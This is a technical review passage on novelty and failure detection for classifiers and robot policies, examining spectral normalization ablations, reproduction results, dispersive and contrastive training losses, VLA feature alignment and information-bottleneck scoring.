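In image classifiers, spectral normalization makes novel inputs at most slightly easier to detect. Adding it to an otherwise unchanged method usually changed the AUROC on photographs by less than 0.02, although the gain was 0.05 on one pair of datasets. A robot may benefit even less, because spectral normalization preserves distances between pixel values, and the changes that alter the most pixels are often not the ones that make a policy fail.

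### Ablations of SNGP and DDU

SNGP adds both spectral normalization and a Gaussian process output layer to an ordinary classifier, so its results alone don't show that preserving distance helps. Ablations can test this by removing one component and keeping the rest. Liu and colleagues trained each version of their classifier ten times, and Mukhoti and colleagues trained DDU's network 25 times with spectral normalization and 25 times without. For photographs, both groups used a Wide ResNet, a type of residual network.

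| Familiar data | Novel data | Method | AUROC without spectral normalization | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | SNGP | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | SNGP | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| Requests to a chatbot | Requests outside its services | SNGP | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of bacteria discovered later | SNGP | 0.654 | 0.672 |
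| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | DDU | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | DDU | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | DDU | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | DDU | 0.781 | 0.831 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet contains reduced-size photographs of 200 kinds of objects. The SNGP rows use the classifier's confidence as the score, and the DDU rows use the density of the embedding.

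On photographs, the Gaussian process accounts for nearly all of SNGP's advantage. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.946. Adding only spectral normalization gave 0.945, and adding only the Gaussian process gave 0.964. The choice of score also mattered more than spectral normalization. Liu and colleagues reached 0.984 on the same pair of datasets with a score based on the size of the class outputs before the network converts them to probabilities.

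DDU provides better evidence for spectral normalization. The score rose from 0.961 to 0.979, which means the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.9% to 2.1%. This let a single network match an ensemble of five, which scored 0.977. The gain on Tiny ImageNet was larger, at 0.05.

But one result doesn't fit the explanation that the constraint helps by keeping novel embeddings away from familiar ones. For the classifier trained on CIFAR-100, spectral normalization didn't improve how well the density score detected house numbers, though it raised the AUROC of softmax entropy from 0.774 to 0.854. Softmax entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. If the constraint mainly affected distances between embeddings, the density score should have improved too.

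The gains on chatbot requests and DNA are also hard to attribute to preserved distances. The chatbot classifier is BERT, a transformer, so spectral normalization doesn't guarantee a lower bound. In the DNA test, spectral normalization also raised classification accuracy slightly, so generally better features may explain part of the gain.

Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that skip connections matter more than spectral normalization. After training on CIFAR-10, VGG-16, an older network without skip connections, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.961 for the Wide ResNet without spectral normalization. Adding spectral normalization to VGG-16 raised its AUROC only to 0.896. This agrees with the theory, which requires skip connections. However, the two networks differ in many other ways, and VGG-16 classified less accurately.

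DDU includes two smaller changes that the ablations don't isolate. When a standard residual network halves the resolution, its skip connection usually reads only one pixel of each 2 × 2 square. Mukhoti and colleagues average all four instead. They also use a leaky ReLU, which passes on 1% of each negative value.

Their most striking result has a similar problem. After training on handwritten digits, a residual network with spectral normalization separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.890 for VGG-16 and 0.714 for LeNet, both older networks. But they don't report results for the same residual network without spectral normalization, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the constraint contributed.

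Spectral normalization has a clearer effect on problems that meet more of the theory's conditions. Liu and colleagues trained 12-layer residual networks on points in a plane, including the two moons dataset. The networks map two input numbers to 128, so they don't have to discard information. With a Gaussian process output but no spectral normalization, uncertainty still depended heavily on distance from the boundary between the classes. With spectral normalization, it rose with distance from the data, much like the uncertainty of a Gaussian process applied directly to the points. Euclidean distance is also a suitable measure of how different two of these points are, which is rarely true of images.

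Some novel photographs remain very hard to detect, even for networks with the constraint. Mukhoti and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a deliberately hard set of novel photographs. DDU reached 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one. It improved on softmax entropy, which was at chance for both, but a monitor this weak would be of little use to a robot.

### What did other groups reproduce?

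Mukhoti and colleagues also trained SNGP themselves, using the same network design as Liu and colleagues. They reproduced its advantage over an ordinary classifier at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, where SNGP scored 0.911 and the ordinary classifier 0.894. They didn't reproduce the advantage on house numbers, where SNGP scored 0.940 and the ordinary classifier 0.944.

Postels and colleagues obtained much lower results for DDU. They trained several of these methods on CIFAR-10, five times each, and tested them on the same novel datasets:

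| Novel data | SNGP, original | SNGP, Postels and colleagues | DDU, original | DDU, Postels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.960 | 0.925 | 0.979 | 0.663 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.902 | 0.861 | 0.913 | 0.638 |

Postels and colleagues didn't repeat the original experiments exactly. They used public code for SNGP but wrote their own version of DDU. Their DDU classifier was 88% accurate, compared with 96% in the original, and its embedding had only 100 dimensions. Mukhoti and colleagues' results with a smaller residual network were 0.948 and 0.900, so the choice of network explains little of the gap unless training details also matter. The new results show that spectral normalization alone doesn't guarantee good detection, but they don't disprove the original results.

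The comparison also provides little evidence about strict constraints. Postels and colleagues chose the strength of each constraint by minimising the loss on validation data, which contain only familiar images. For SNGP and DDU, this gave a coefficient of 7, which is far too loose to imply a lower bound. For DUQ, the best weight for the gradient penalty was 0, so their DUQ result on house numbers, 0.843, comes from a network with no distance constraint.

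They also tested whether a stronger constraint gives better uncertainty estimates. They trained on handwritten digits, rotated the test images by up to 180 degrees, and measured how well uncertainty identified the wrong predictions. For DUQ, a stronger gradient penalty correlated with worse results (−0.83). For spectral normalization, the correlations were weaker and had opposite signs (0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for DDU). However, they describe the network as a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers and don't mention skip connections. Without skip connections, spectral normalization limits only how much the network stretches distances, so this experiment doesn't test whether preserving distance helps.

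Postels and colleagues did not test DUE because they expected it to add little to what SNGP would show. The most striking evidence for a constraint comes from DUE's developers, van Amersfoort and colleagues, whose unconstrained Gaussian process model did no better than chance at detecting house numbers as novel. But their other unconstrained model did far better with the same type of encoder, so a different training setup made a much larger difference than spectral normalization did in any of the ablations above.

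### Uncertainty under gradual changes

House numbers differ completely from photographs of animals, but a robot more often meets a familiar scene that has gradually changed. Its monitor should warn when the change starts to cause mistakes. Postels and colleagues tested this by checking whether uncertainty was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. AUROC here is the probability that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one, so it measures error detection rather than novelty detection.

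Postels and colleagues used three tests. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to photographs at five levels of severity. In the other two tests, a network labels every pixel of a street scene. Cityscapes-C corrupts real street photographs in the same way as CIFAR-10-C. For CARLA-C, which uses a driving simulator, they trained the network on midday scenes, then lowered the sun step by step and added rain.

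| Score | CIFAR-10-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy of an ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

SNGP did better than the ordinary network on artificial corruptions but only matched it in the driving simulator. The improvement probably comes from the Gaussian process rather than spectral normalization. In Liu and colleagues' ablation on corrupted CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.153 to 0.100 with the Gaussian process alone, and to 0.099 with both.

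DDU did worse than the ordinary network in all three tests, and in the simulator it did slightly worse than chance. Postels and colleagues suggest that the position of an embedding reflects many properties of the input that are unrelated to whether the prediction is right. For example, a road at dusk may have unusual features even though the network labels it correctly. A density score would correctly mark the road as unfamiliar, but it would be a mistake to interpret that as a sign of error. A robot monitor has the same problem when the policy can cope with a new scene, and an encoder that preserves more distances can make the problem worse.

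### Earlier layers of an ordinary network

If only the last layers merge novel inputs with familiar ones, a monitor can use the output of an earlier layer, and the network needs no retraining. Jimenez and Katzfuss call this a probabilistic skip connection. They choose a layer that separates the classes but has not collapsed, and compress its output to a few combinations of channels and positions that account for most of the variation across the training images. They then fit a distance-aware model, such as a Gaussian process or a mixture of Gaussians, to the compressed features.

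With their method, VGG-16 performed as well as a residual network trained with spectral normalization, even though VGG-16 has no skip connections and did badly in Mukhoti and colleagues' ablations. Those ablations computed the density score from the output of the last convolutional layer. The poor result may be partly due to that choice, since an earlier layer apparently kept the differences needed for the score.

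The method would need some changes to work on a robot policy, because its rule for choosing a layer depends on class labels, which continuous actions don't have. Jimenez and Katzfuss mention an earlier method, the deep Vecchia ensemble, that fits a model to every intermediate layer and combines them. Researchers have demonstrated it only for predicting continuous values, so it fits a policy more naturally. Compression is also risky, since a similar step is probably part of the reason SmolVLA's context score didn't reflect the false gripper position.

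### Which distance should the encoder preserve?

Postels and colleagues suspect that stronger constraints didn't reliably help because Euclidean distance between images is a poor measure of how different they are.

Suppose a camera looks down at a table and produces a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels, each covering 5 mm. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The table has the value 0.6, and a cup that covers 10 × 10 pixels has the value 0.2.

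If somebody moves the cup 3 cm to the right, 60 pixels change from cup to table and 60 change from table to cup, each by 0.4. The distance between the old and new images is

√(120 × 0.4²) ≈ 4.4.

If somebody instead halves the light, the 9,900 table pixels each change by 0.3 and the 100 cup pixels by 0.1. The distance is

√(9,900 × 0.3² + 100 × 0.1²) ≈ 29.9.

Dimming the lights therefore moves the image almost seven times as far as moving the cup does, although the correct motion changes only when the cup moves. Once the cup's old and new positions no longer overlap, 200 pixels differ and the distance stays at 5.7, whether the cup has moved 6 cm or 40 cm.

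A strict distance constraint forces the encoder to keep this order. Eight residual blocks with α = 0.1 multiply every distance by between 0.43 and 2.14, so the moved cup can shift the embedding by at most 9.4, while the dimmed lights must shift it by at least 12.9. Suppose all the demonstrations were in full light, but one of the rollouts used to set the alarm threshold succeeded in half light. If the threshold is the largest nearest-neighbour distance in those rollouts, it is about 12.9 or more, and the monitor can't flag the moved cup. An unconstrained encoder could have learned to ignore the light and respond strongly to the cup.

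SmolVLA's encoder seems to have done something like this without a distance constraint, since a score on its wrist-camera features detected a target moved by 10 cm almost as well as it detected lights dimmed to 40%.

Preprocessing can change which distance the constraint preserves. If the developer divides each image by its average brightness, the dimmed image becomes identical to the original, so the distance between them is 0. Moving the cup leaves the average brightness the same, so the division does not remove that difference. This works only for harmless changes that the developer can predict and remove. Dividing by the average would not remove a shadow that falls across half the table.

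Data augmentation is a more flexible option that teaches the network which differences to ignore by training it on distorted copies of its images with the same labels. When Liu and colleagues added it to their classifier with a Gaussian process but no spectral normalization, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.964 to 0.978. Adding spectral normalization as well gave 0.976. They argue that augmentation matches a meaningful distance more closely than spectral normalization does, but only near the training data.

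### The case for the policy's own embedding

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* takes the opposite approach to distance preservation. Its monitor, FIPER, scores the policy's learned embedding because anomalies there should indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw observations. The action head receives only the embedding, so a lighting change that doesn't affect the embedding doesn't affect the robot's actions, and no alarm is needed if the usual actions still work.

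The argument doesn't cover cases where the usual actions no longer work, such as a spatula on the towel.

FIPER's experiments cover three simulated tasks and two on real robots. Rollouts were grouped by whether the scene was familiar and whether the robot succeeded. A good failure score should be higher when the robot fails in a familiar scene than when it succeeds in an altered one. On average, FIPER's embedding score was, and by a larger gap than two competing scores, one based on clusters and the other on a learned density.

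But both competing scores also use the policy's embedding, so the comparison shows only which score separates these groups best. Testing whether the embedding is better than the raw images would require fitting the same score to both.

In practice, FIPER's embedding score was no more accurate than the learned density. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.67 across the five tasks, compared with 0.69 for the learned density and 0.61 for the clusters, although it raised alarms earlier than the learned density. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a monitor catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.5. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, the embedding score's balanced accuracy was only 0.55, and it raised alarms after 2% of the available time on average. This suggests that the score was too sensitive rather than that the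 features had collapsed.

The complete monitor raises an alarm only if the policy's actions are also uncertain. It samples many possible action sequences and estimates their entropy. The entropy is low if the actions fall into a few tight groups, even if those groups are far apart, and high if the actions are scattered. This helps the monitor avoid false alarms on new scenes that the policy can handle. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.78. But checking the actions can't compensate for feature collapse, because two scenes with the same embedding also get the same distribution of actions.

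The altered scenes were also unlikely to reveal collapse. They included blocks of different sizes, targets in new places, differently shaped T-blocks, and new starting positions for a rope and a chair. A policy needs to represent most of these properties to do its task. A foreign object or a new obstacle would be a harder test, because the demonstrations don't train the encoder to represent it.

A fair test of distance preservation would train the same policy with and without the constraint and apply the same score to both embeddings in scenes like these. FIPER's experiments compare ways of scoring an embedding, not ways of training the encoder, so they can't show whether a constraint would help.

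### Why distinct embeddings can still look familiar

Even if no two inputs share an embedding, a density score still has to assign the novel embedding a lower density than familiar ones.

Suppose each familiar embedding consists of 512 independent numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Almost all of these embeddings lie about √512 ≈ 22.6 from the centre, because their squared deviations sum to about 512. But the density is highest at the centre. If a covered camera produces an embedding there, it will have a higher Gaussian density than any training embedding, and so be scored as more familiar, even though it is far from all of them.

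A nearest-neighbour score fails in the same way. With 10,000 training embeddings, a point at the centre is about 20 away from its nearest neighbour, while a new familiar embedding is about 29 away from its own, because it and its neighbour usually deviate from the centre in different directions. Real embeddings are less regular, but the same failure can occur whenever they vary in many directions and a novel input produces only weak features.

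An encoder can also change densities much more than distances. Suppose an encoder maps the eight numbers of a robot's state to eight new ones and multiplies every distance by between 0.43 and 2.14. It might scale all eight directions by 0.43 around a rare state, which packs the embeddings more tightly, and by 2.14 around a common state, which spreads them out. The rare state's density then rises relative to the common one's by a factor of (2.14/0.43)⁸, or about 380,000. A state that is 100,000 times rarer would therefore have the higher density and look more familiar, even though every distance stayed within the bounds.

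Postels and colleagues note that invertible networks, which keep all the information in the input and estimate its density directly, can still fail to recognise novel data. They expect similar failures from density models that use embeddings retaining a lot of information about the input.

A detector can fail even when the encoder hasn't collapsed novel inputs onto familiar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that if the density ranges of novel and familiar inputs don't overlap, none of the novel inputs tested can have collapsed onto the familiar ones, because identical embeddings have identical densities. Overlapping ranges don't prove collapse. In the covered-camera example, the encoder doesn't need retraining, because a monitor that also flags unusually *high* densities would detect the problem.

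## Can auxiliary training objectives keep novel inputs apart?

Auxiliary objectives can raise a policy's success rate, but there is little evidence that they keep novel inputs apart from familiar ones. *MP1*, *DM1* and Zou and colleagues push training embeddings apart and report higher success rates, but they don't test novelty detection. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) measured both success rate and novelty detection for a navigation policy, with good results, but did not check whether the policy would have detected novelty just as well without the auxiliary objective.

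An auxiliary objective is a second loss that training adds to the task loss:

L = L_task + λ·L_aux,

where λ sets its strength. Unlike spectral normalization, it can favour some differences between images over others, so it doesn't have to treat a dimmed lamp as a bigger change than a moved cup. But training can compute it only on the images it has. Its effect on a novel scene depends on how the encoder generalises.

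### Pushing a batch apart

Training processes the demonstrations in small batches. A dispersive loss is high when the embeddings in a batch lie close together. *MP1* uses

L_disp = log E[exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/τ)],

where E averages over all pairs in the batch, including each embedding paired with itself, and τ is a distance scale, here 1.

In a batch of two embeddings 0.1 apart, the four pairs contribute 1, 1, 0.990 and 0.990, which average 0.995, so the loss is −0.005. At a distance of 2, they contribute 1, 1, 0.018 and 0.018, and the loss is −0.675. The loss can't fall below log ½ ≈ −0.693, so moving the two even further apart barely lowers it.

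The loss also has no effect on two embeddings that coincide exactly. At distance d, the loss falls with increasing distance at a rate of 2d·e^(−d²)/(1 + e^(−d²)). This is 0.54 at d = 1 and 0.10 at d = 0.1, but 0 at d = 0. Zou and colleagues describe the push as stronger for closer embeddings, which in this example is true only down to a distance of about 0.9. Two training images rarely get exactly the same embedding, but the loss also does little to separate embeddings that have nearly merged.

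Zou and colleagues also tried a cosine version, which compares only the directions of the embeddings, and a hinge version, max(0, ε − d²)², which stops pushing embeddings apart once their squared distance reaches ε. *DM1* adds a version based on the covariance matrix of the batch. It penalises any coordinate of the embedding whose variance falls below a minimum, and it also penalises correlations between coordinates. This counteracts the flattening that Andriopoulos and colleagues found in regression networks, since a flattened embedding has coordinates that barely vary or that vary together.

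The distance-based formula printed in *DM1* doesn't reward spreading embeddings apart, if its average runs over pairs of different embeddings. The loss is lowest when every embedding is equally far from all the others, including when all the distances are zero. Three identical embeddings give a loss of log 2, and so do three at the corners of a large equilateral triangle. The formula may be a misprint, because *DM1* describes the loss as maximising distances.

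Whether the loss helps a monitor also depends on which features it spreads out. *MP1* and Zou and colleagues apply it inside the action head, where the features depend on both the scene and the random noise that the policy turns into an action. The same scene with different noise already produces different features there, so the network can lower the loss partly by responding more strongly to the noise. Density scores are usually computed from the encoder's features, which the loss affects only indirectly. *DM1* applies the loss to separate embeddings of the time step, the noise and the observation, and a monitor would use the observation embedding.

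### Success rates with and without dispersion

*MP1* compares its policy with and without the dispersive loss on ten of its 37 simulated tasks, using ten demonstrations per task. The average success rate rose from 54.7% to 59.1% with the loss. More than half of this gain came from one task, pushing an object, where success rose from 50.7% to 74.0%. The average gain on the other nine tasks was 2.3 percentage points, which is small given that results on some tasks varied by several points between the three training runs. Still, all ten tasks improved, which would be unlikely if the loss had no effect.

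Zou and colleagues trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks by behaviour cloning, then improved them with reinforcement learning. They used dispersion only in the cloning stage.

| Task | Relative gain from dispersion after cloning | Final success without dispersion | Final success with dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 3.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Move a can | 19.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
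| Fit a square block | 31.3% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 36.2% | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The gains after cloning are percentages of the original success rate. With two arms, success rose from 36.7% to 50%. Each gain is also for the best of five variants on that task, so it overstates what a developer could expect from choosing one variant in advance. The cosine version lowered success at lifting by 5.7%. On the square-block task, a weight of λ = 0.5 raised success, but λ = 0.3 lowered it below the baseline.

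Zou and colleagues report an average improvement of 26.1% across the four tasks after reinforcement learning, but that figure averages only the relative gains on the two tasks that improved, 7.2% and 45%. The average across all four is about 13%. The gain on the two-arm task is still large, and it carried over to a real robot, where success rose from 45% to 70%. This task needs precise timing and alignment, so confusing similar scenes probably hurts performance most there.

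The results in *DM1* are less consistent. It reports that success at moving a can rose from 60–70% to 75–80%, with gains of 10–20 percentage points on the three harder tasks. But in its table of rewards, adding dispersion to the same policy raised the reward in 13 of 24 combinations of task, weight and number of generation steps, and lowered it in the other 11. With a weight of 0.5 and one generation step, dispersion lowered the reward on all four tasks. When *DM1* added the covariance version to a different policy, the reward on the two-arm task fell from 62.6 to 3.5 in one setting.

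### What dispersion does to a spatula

All three papers aim to prevent representation collapse, in which the policy confuses training scenes that need different actions. Separating those scenes from one another doesn't necessarily separate novel scenes from them.

Suppose the toy encoder for towel position u and object height v outputs (a·u, b·v). Every demonstration has v = 0, so the distance between two demonstrations' embeddings depends only on a and u. A dispersive loss increases a but gives b no gradient. If b is 0, a towel with a spatula on it still has the same embedding as a bare towel in the same position, however far apart the loss pushes the demonstrations' embeddings.

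Dispersion can make detection worse. Let b be 0.3, so that a spatula with v = 2 shifts the embedding by 0.6. Suppose new but familiar scenes differ from their nearest demonstration by up to 0.2 in u, and the monitor's threshold is the largest resulting distance, 0.2a. With a = 1, the threshold is 0.2 and the monitor flags the spatula. If dispersion raises a to 5, the threshold becomes 1 and the monitor no longer flags it. A score that rescales each direction by its spread would avoid this problem.

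Dispersion could help when the novelty is an extreme value of something that did vary in training. Suppose v is the brightness of the room instead. Behaviour cloning allows the encoder to drop brightness, but a dispersive loss favours keeping it because encoding it spreads the embeddings out. An unusually dark room would then stand out. However, the loss also favours encoding shadows and camera noise, so a monitor on such an encoder may raise more false alarms.

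The success rates don't show which of these effects dominates. As with distance constraints, testing this would require comparing the same density score on encoders trained with and without the loss.

### Reconstruction and contrastive learning

An encoder can also learn to retain image content whether or not the action depends on it. In reconstruction, a second network, the decoder g, maps the embedding h(x) back to an estimate of the image x, and training minimizes the loss ‖x − g(h(x))‖².

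A reconstruction loss rewards the encoder for keeping whatever changes the most pixels. In the 100 × 100 image of a cup on a table from the discussion of pixel distances, leaving out the cup gives an error of 100 × 0.4² = 16, while reconstructing a dimmed scene in full light gives an error of 892. An encoder with limited capacity reduces the error about 56 times as much by recording the light as by recording the cup.

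Reconstruction doesn't ensure that the embedding preserves distances either. If the encoder multiplies v by 0.01 and the decoder multiplies it by 100, the reconstruction is perfect, but a large change in v barely moves the embedding. And if v is 0 in every training image, the decoder can always output 0, so minimizing the loss doesn't require the encoder to respond to v.

Contrastive learning gives the developer more control over what the encoder keeps. It pushes different images apart, as a dispersive loss does, but also pulls chosen pairs together. Such a pair often consists of two altered copies of one image. In the form that Zou and colleagues start from, the loss for an embedding z with partner z⁺ is

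L = D(z, z⁺)/τ + log Σⱼ exp(−D(z, zⱼ)/τ),

where D is a measure of distance, such as the squared Euclidean distance, and the sum covers the partner and the other images in the batch. Dispersive losses keep only the second term.

For example, let τ = 1 and let the squared distance to the partner be 0.04. If the only other image is at a squared distance of 4, the loss is 0.02. If the other image is as close as the partner, the loss is 0.69. The encoder lowers the loss by discarding differences between partners while keeping the features that distinguish one image from another.

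The choice of partners therefore determines which novel features the encoder preserves. If partners differ only in brightness, the encoder learns to discard brightness and can devote its capacity to the cup. But a common way to make altered copies is to cover random parts of an image with grey patches. This would teach the encoder to ignore a patch on the towel, which is a problem for a monitor that must detect a spatula there.

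Both objectives keep novel inputs apart better when the encoder trains on a large, varied set of images than on demonstrations from one kitchen, because the varied set covers more kinds of objects and scenes. A VLA starts from an encoder already trained this way, so the practical problem is to keep what the encoder has learned while the policy learns to act.

### What action training removes from a VLA

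*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) measured how much visual knowledge a VLA loses when it learns to act. It compared OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, with Prismatic, the vision-language model OpenVLA was built from.

Kachaev and colleagues showed Prismatic and OpenVLA photographs of cups, bottles and knives with a question such as "Do you see a cup?", and plotted the embedding of the object's name in two dimensions. Prismatic's embeddings formed a separate cluster for each object, while OpenVLA's overlapped. The researchers treat the plots as illustrations, since this kind of projection distorts distances. Attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a model draws on most, agreed with the plots. OpenVLA's attention often spread into the background or onto other objects.

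They also built a set of eight simulated tasks in which the robot has to put a carrot on the board that matches an instruction, such as the one with a particular traffic sign. The carrot is easy to grasp, so most failures should come from choosing the wrong board. Prismatic can't control a robot, so it instead had to say whether the matching board was in the picture and where. Its average success rate was 0.54, compared with 0.37 for OpenVLA. The gap was largest for public information signs (0.62 against 0.24) and weather icons (0.62 against 0.32). Both models scored 0.69 on colours, perhaps because robot data often require a policy to tell colours apart.

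Part of the gap may come from the difference between answering a question and moving an arm. A cleaner comparison uses a linear probe on the model's frozen features to recognise 100 kinds of objects in photographs. The probe's accuracy on OpenVLA was 79.9% before fine-tuning on a new set of robot tasks and 77.5% afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore removed some visual information, but the features still distinguished most of the objects.

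None of these tests measures feature collapse directly. They show whether the model can distinguish a cup from a knife, while a monitor has to distinguish an unfamiliar object from the training scenes. If all unfamiliar objects shared one embedding far from every demonstration, the probe could not separate them, but the monitor would still detect them all. A probe can also succeed where a density score fails.

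### Aligning a VLA with a frozen vision model

To limit this loss, Kachaev and colleagues keep the VLA's features close to those of a separate vision model, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. For each training image:

1. The teacher turns each patch of the image into a vector zⱼ. This can happen once, before training starts.
2. The VLA processes the same image, and its vectors for the same patches are taken from layer 16, near the middle of its transformer.
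3. A small network with fixed weights converts each of these vectors from 4,096 numbers to the teacher's 768. Call the result uⱼ.
4. The alignment loss is minus the average cosine similarity between uⱼ and zⱼ over all patches.

They add this loss to the action loss with a weight of 0.2. If the average similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the total loss falls by 0.08.

The network in step 3 has to stay fixed, because a trainable one could learn to imitate the teacher by itself and leave the VLA's own features unchanged. When Kachaev and colleagues used a trainable network, average success on new objects and instructions fell from 0.61 to 0.54.

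If alignment were perfect on every possible scene, feature collapse could not occur wherever the teacher's vectors point in different directions. Two scenes with the same VLA features would have the same uⱼ, which could not match two different directions. But training aligns the features only on demonstrations. These do not include a towel with a spatula on it, so whether the alignment holds for that scene depends on how much its patches resemble those in training.

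Kachaev and colleagues trained OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations of picking up objects, then changed the scenes in 13 ways. The table gives average success rates for three groups of changes.

| Training method | New objects and instructions | New textures and image noise | New positions and movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action loss only | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Alignment by cosine similarity | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
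| Alignment by a contrastive loss | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Vision encoder frozen | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Cosine alignment raised average success across the 13 conditions from 0.54 to 0.60. Success rose in 12 of them and fell from 0.23 to 0.20 in the other, where an object was moved partway through the task. Alignment also raised the probe's accuracy to 82.1%, above its level before fine-tuning.

The contrastive version helped in two groups but slightly reduced success with new textures. Freezing the vision encoder made the policy fail almost completely. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the frozen features no longer matched the parts of the network that were still being trained. Other developers train VLAs with frozen vision-language backbones, so this failure may be specific to this setup.

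The size of the gain is uncertain because Kachaev and colleagues compared different teachers, layers and weights on the same altered scenes and reported the best combination. With four larger values of λ, average success was between 0.56 and 0.58, so the improvement was 2 to 4 percentage points instead of 6.5. The teacher matters too. With SigLIP, a model trained to match images and captions, the detailed results for new objects and instructions average 0.40, which is below the 0.53 for no alignment. (The summary gives 0.54 for the same teacher.)

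Better performance in altered scenes also doesn't mean that those scenes would be easier for a monitor to detect. A policy may cope with a new tablecloth because its features hardly change when the tablecloth does, and a density score would then be lower. Success with new textures doesn't show how the policy would represent a spatula on the towel, either.

A developer who only wants to monitor the robot can skip the alignment and compute the density score on the frozen teacher's features. In Yang and colleagues' image tests, a frozen DINOv2 separated other domains from the training data almost perfectly. But the teacher's features may change for reasons that don't affect the policy. Alignment might give a monitor some of the teacher's sensitivity while keeping the score tied to what the policy uses, but this needs testing.

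### Scoring novelty with an information bottleneck

InFeR takes a route that looks wrong at first, because it adds a loss that compresses the embedding. Wang and colleagues retrain a navigation policy from scratch with a variational information bottleneck. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of the embedding. During training, the policy draws a random embedding z from this distribution and computes the action from it. The loss is

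−E[log p(a|z)] + β·KL,

where p(a|z) is the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action a and β sets the strength of the compression. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. For distributions of this kind, it equals

KL = ½ Σ(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

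with the sum over all coordinates.

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL but gives the action head no information about the scene. A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 carries information and adds 0.82 to the KL. Training therefore moves a coordinate away from the standard Gaussian only if this improves the predicted action enough to outweigh the added KL.

At run time, the same KL is the novelty score. Training has kept it low only on familiar scenes, so an unfamiliar pattern may push some coordinates far from 0. If μ rises from 1 to 3 in the example above, the coordinate's contribution increases from 0.82 to 4.82. The method needs only two small extra layers, for the means and standard deviations, and sets its alarm threshold much as Xu and colleagues do.

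This bottleneck is the variational form of the loss in Yang and colleagues' theorem. The theorem covers only the training distribution, so the encoder could still respond to novel scenes. Suppose one coordinate has mean b·v, where v is the object height introduced earlier. Since v is 0 in every demonstration, the coordinate adds no penalty for any value of b, so compression doesn't shrink b. With b = 2, a spatula with v = 2 gives a mean of 4 and adds 8 to the score.

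With b = 0.3, though, the spatula adds only 0.18, which ordinary variation would probably hide. A change that affects many coordinates is easier to detect. If it shifts 100 of them by 0.6 each, the score rises by 18. The method should therefore detect a blacked-out camera or a wall in front of the robot more reliably than a small object.

The compression does remove the response to anything that varied in training without affecting the action. If v is brightness again, a response to it adds ½b²·E[v²] to the average KL without improving the action, so training drives b to 0. Ordinary behaviour cloning could have left the encoder with some sensitivity to light, but this loss does not. That suits a monitor that should ignore harmless changes, but it becomes a problem if a change that was harmless in the demonstrations becomes harmful, for instance when a room is so dark that the camera can't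 show an obstacle.

The score also measures distance from the standard Gaussian rather than from the demonstrations, so a novel scene can score lower than a familiar one. A familiar scene that calls for a precise manoeuvre may need a coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.2, which adds 3.13 to the score. A novel scene with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds only 0.82 and so looks more familiar. A novel scene that leaves every coordinate at μ = 0 and σ = 1 scores 0, the lowest possible value. This resembles the covered-camera problem with density scores.

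### How well did InFeR detect failures?

Wang and colleagues tested the score on 180 recorded trajectories of ten seconds each. Half were normal, and in the other half a failure began after eight seconds: the camera images turned black, an obstacle blocked the path, or something suddenly moved into the robot's way at close range. A monitor counted as detecting the failure if it flagged any image from that moment on. Half of the recordings came from new kinds of places, an office and a garden, so a monitor that flagged every new location would have raised many false alarms.

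They compared two InFeR policies with these monitors:

- a normalizing flow, which estimates the probability density of the images
- random network distillation, the method behind FIPER's embedding score
- an autoencoder, which uses its reconstruction error as the score
- a variational autoencoder, which also learns to reconstruct images but has a KL penalty like InFeR's. They scored it once by its reconstruction error and once by its KL.

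InFeR-DEC, the version based on a navigation policy called DECISION, clearly outperformed both the other version, InFeR-INet, and the other monitors. It combines information from several past images, while InFeR-INet and most of the other monitors use only the current one. Wang and colleagues think this explains the difference between their two policies, and it may also explain part of InFeR-DEC's lead over the other monitors.

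The variational autoencoder is the most informative comparison because its two scores come from the same weights. Its KL score detected failures better than its reconstruction error did. Reconstruction scores worked poorly on blocked paths with few visual features, since a blank wall is easy to reconstruct even if the robot is about to hit it. They also sometimes flagged harmless fine texture. So some of InFeR's advantage over reconstruction comes from the choice of score, not from training the encoder to predict actions.

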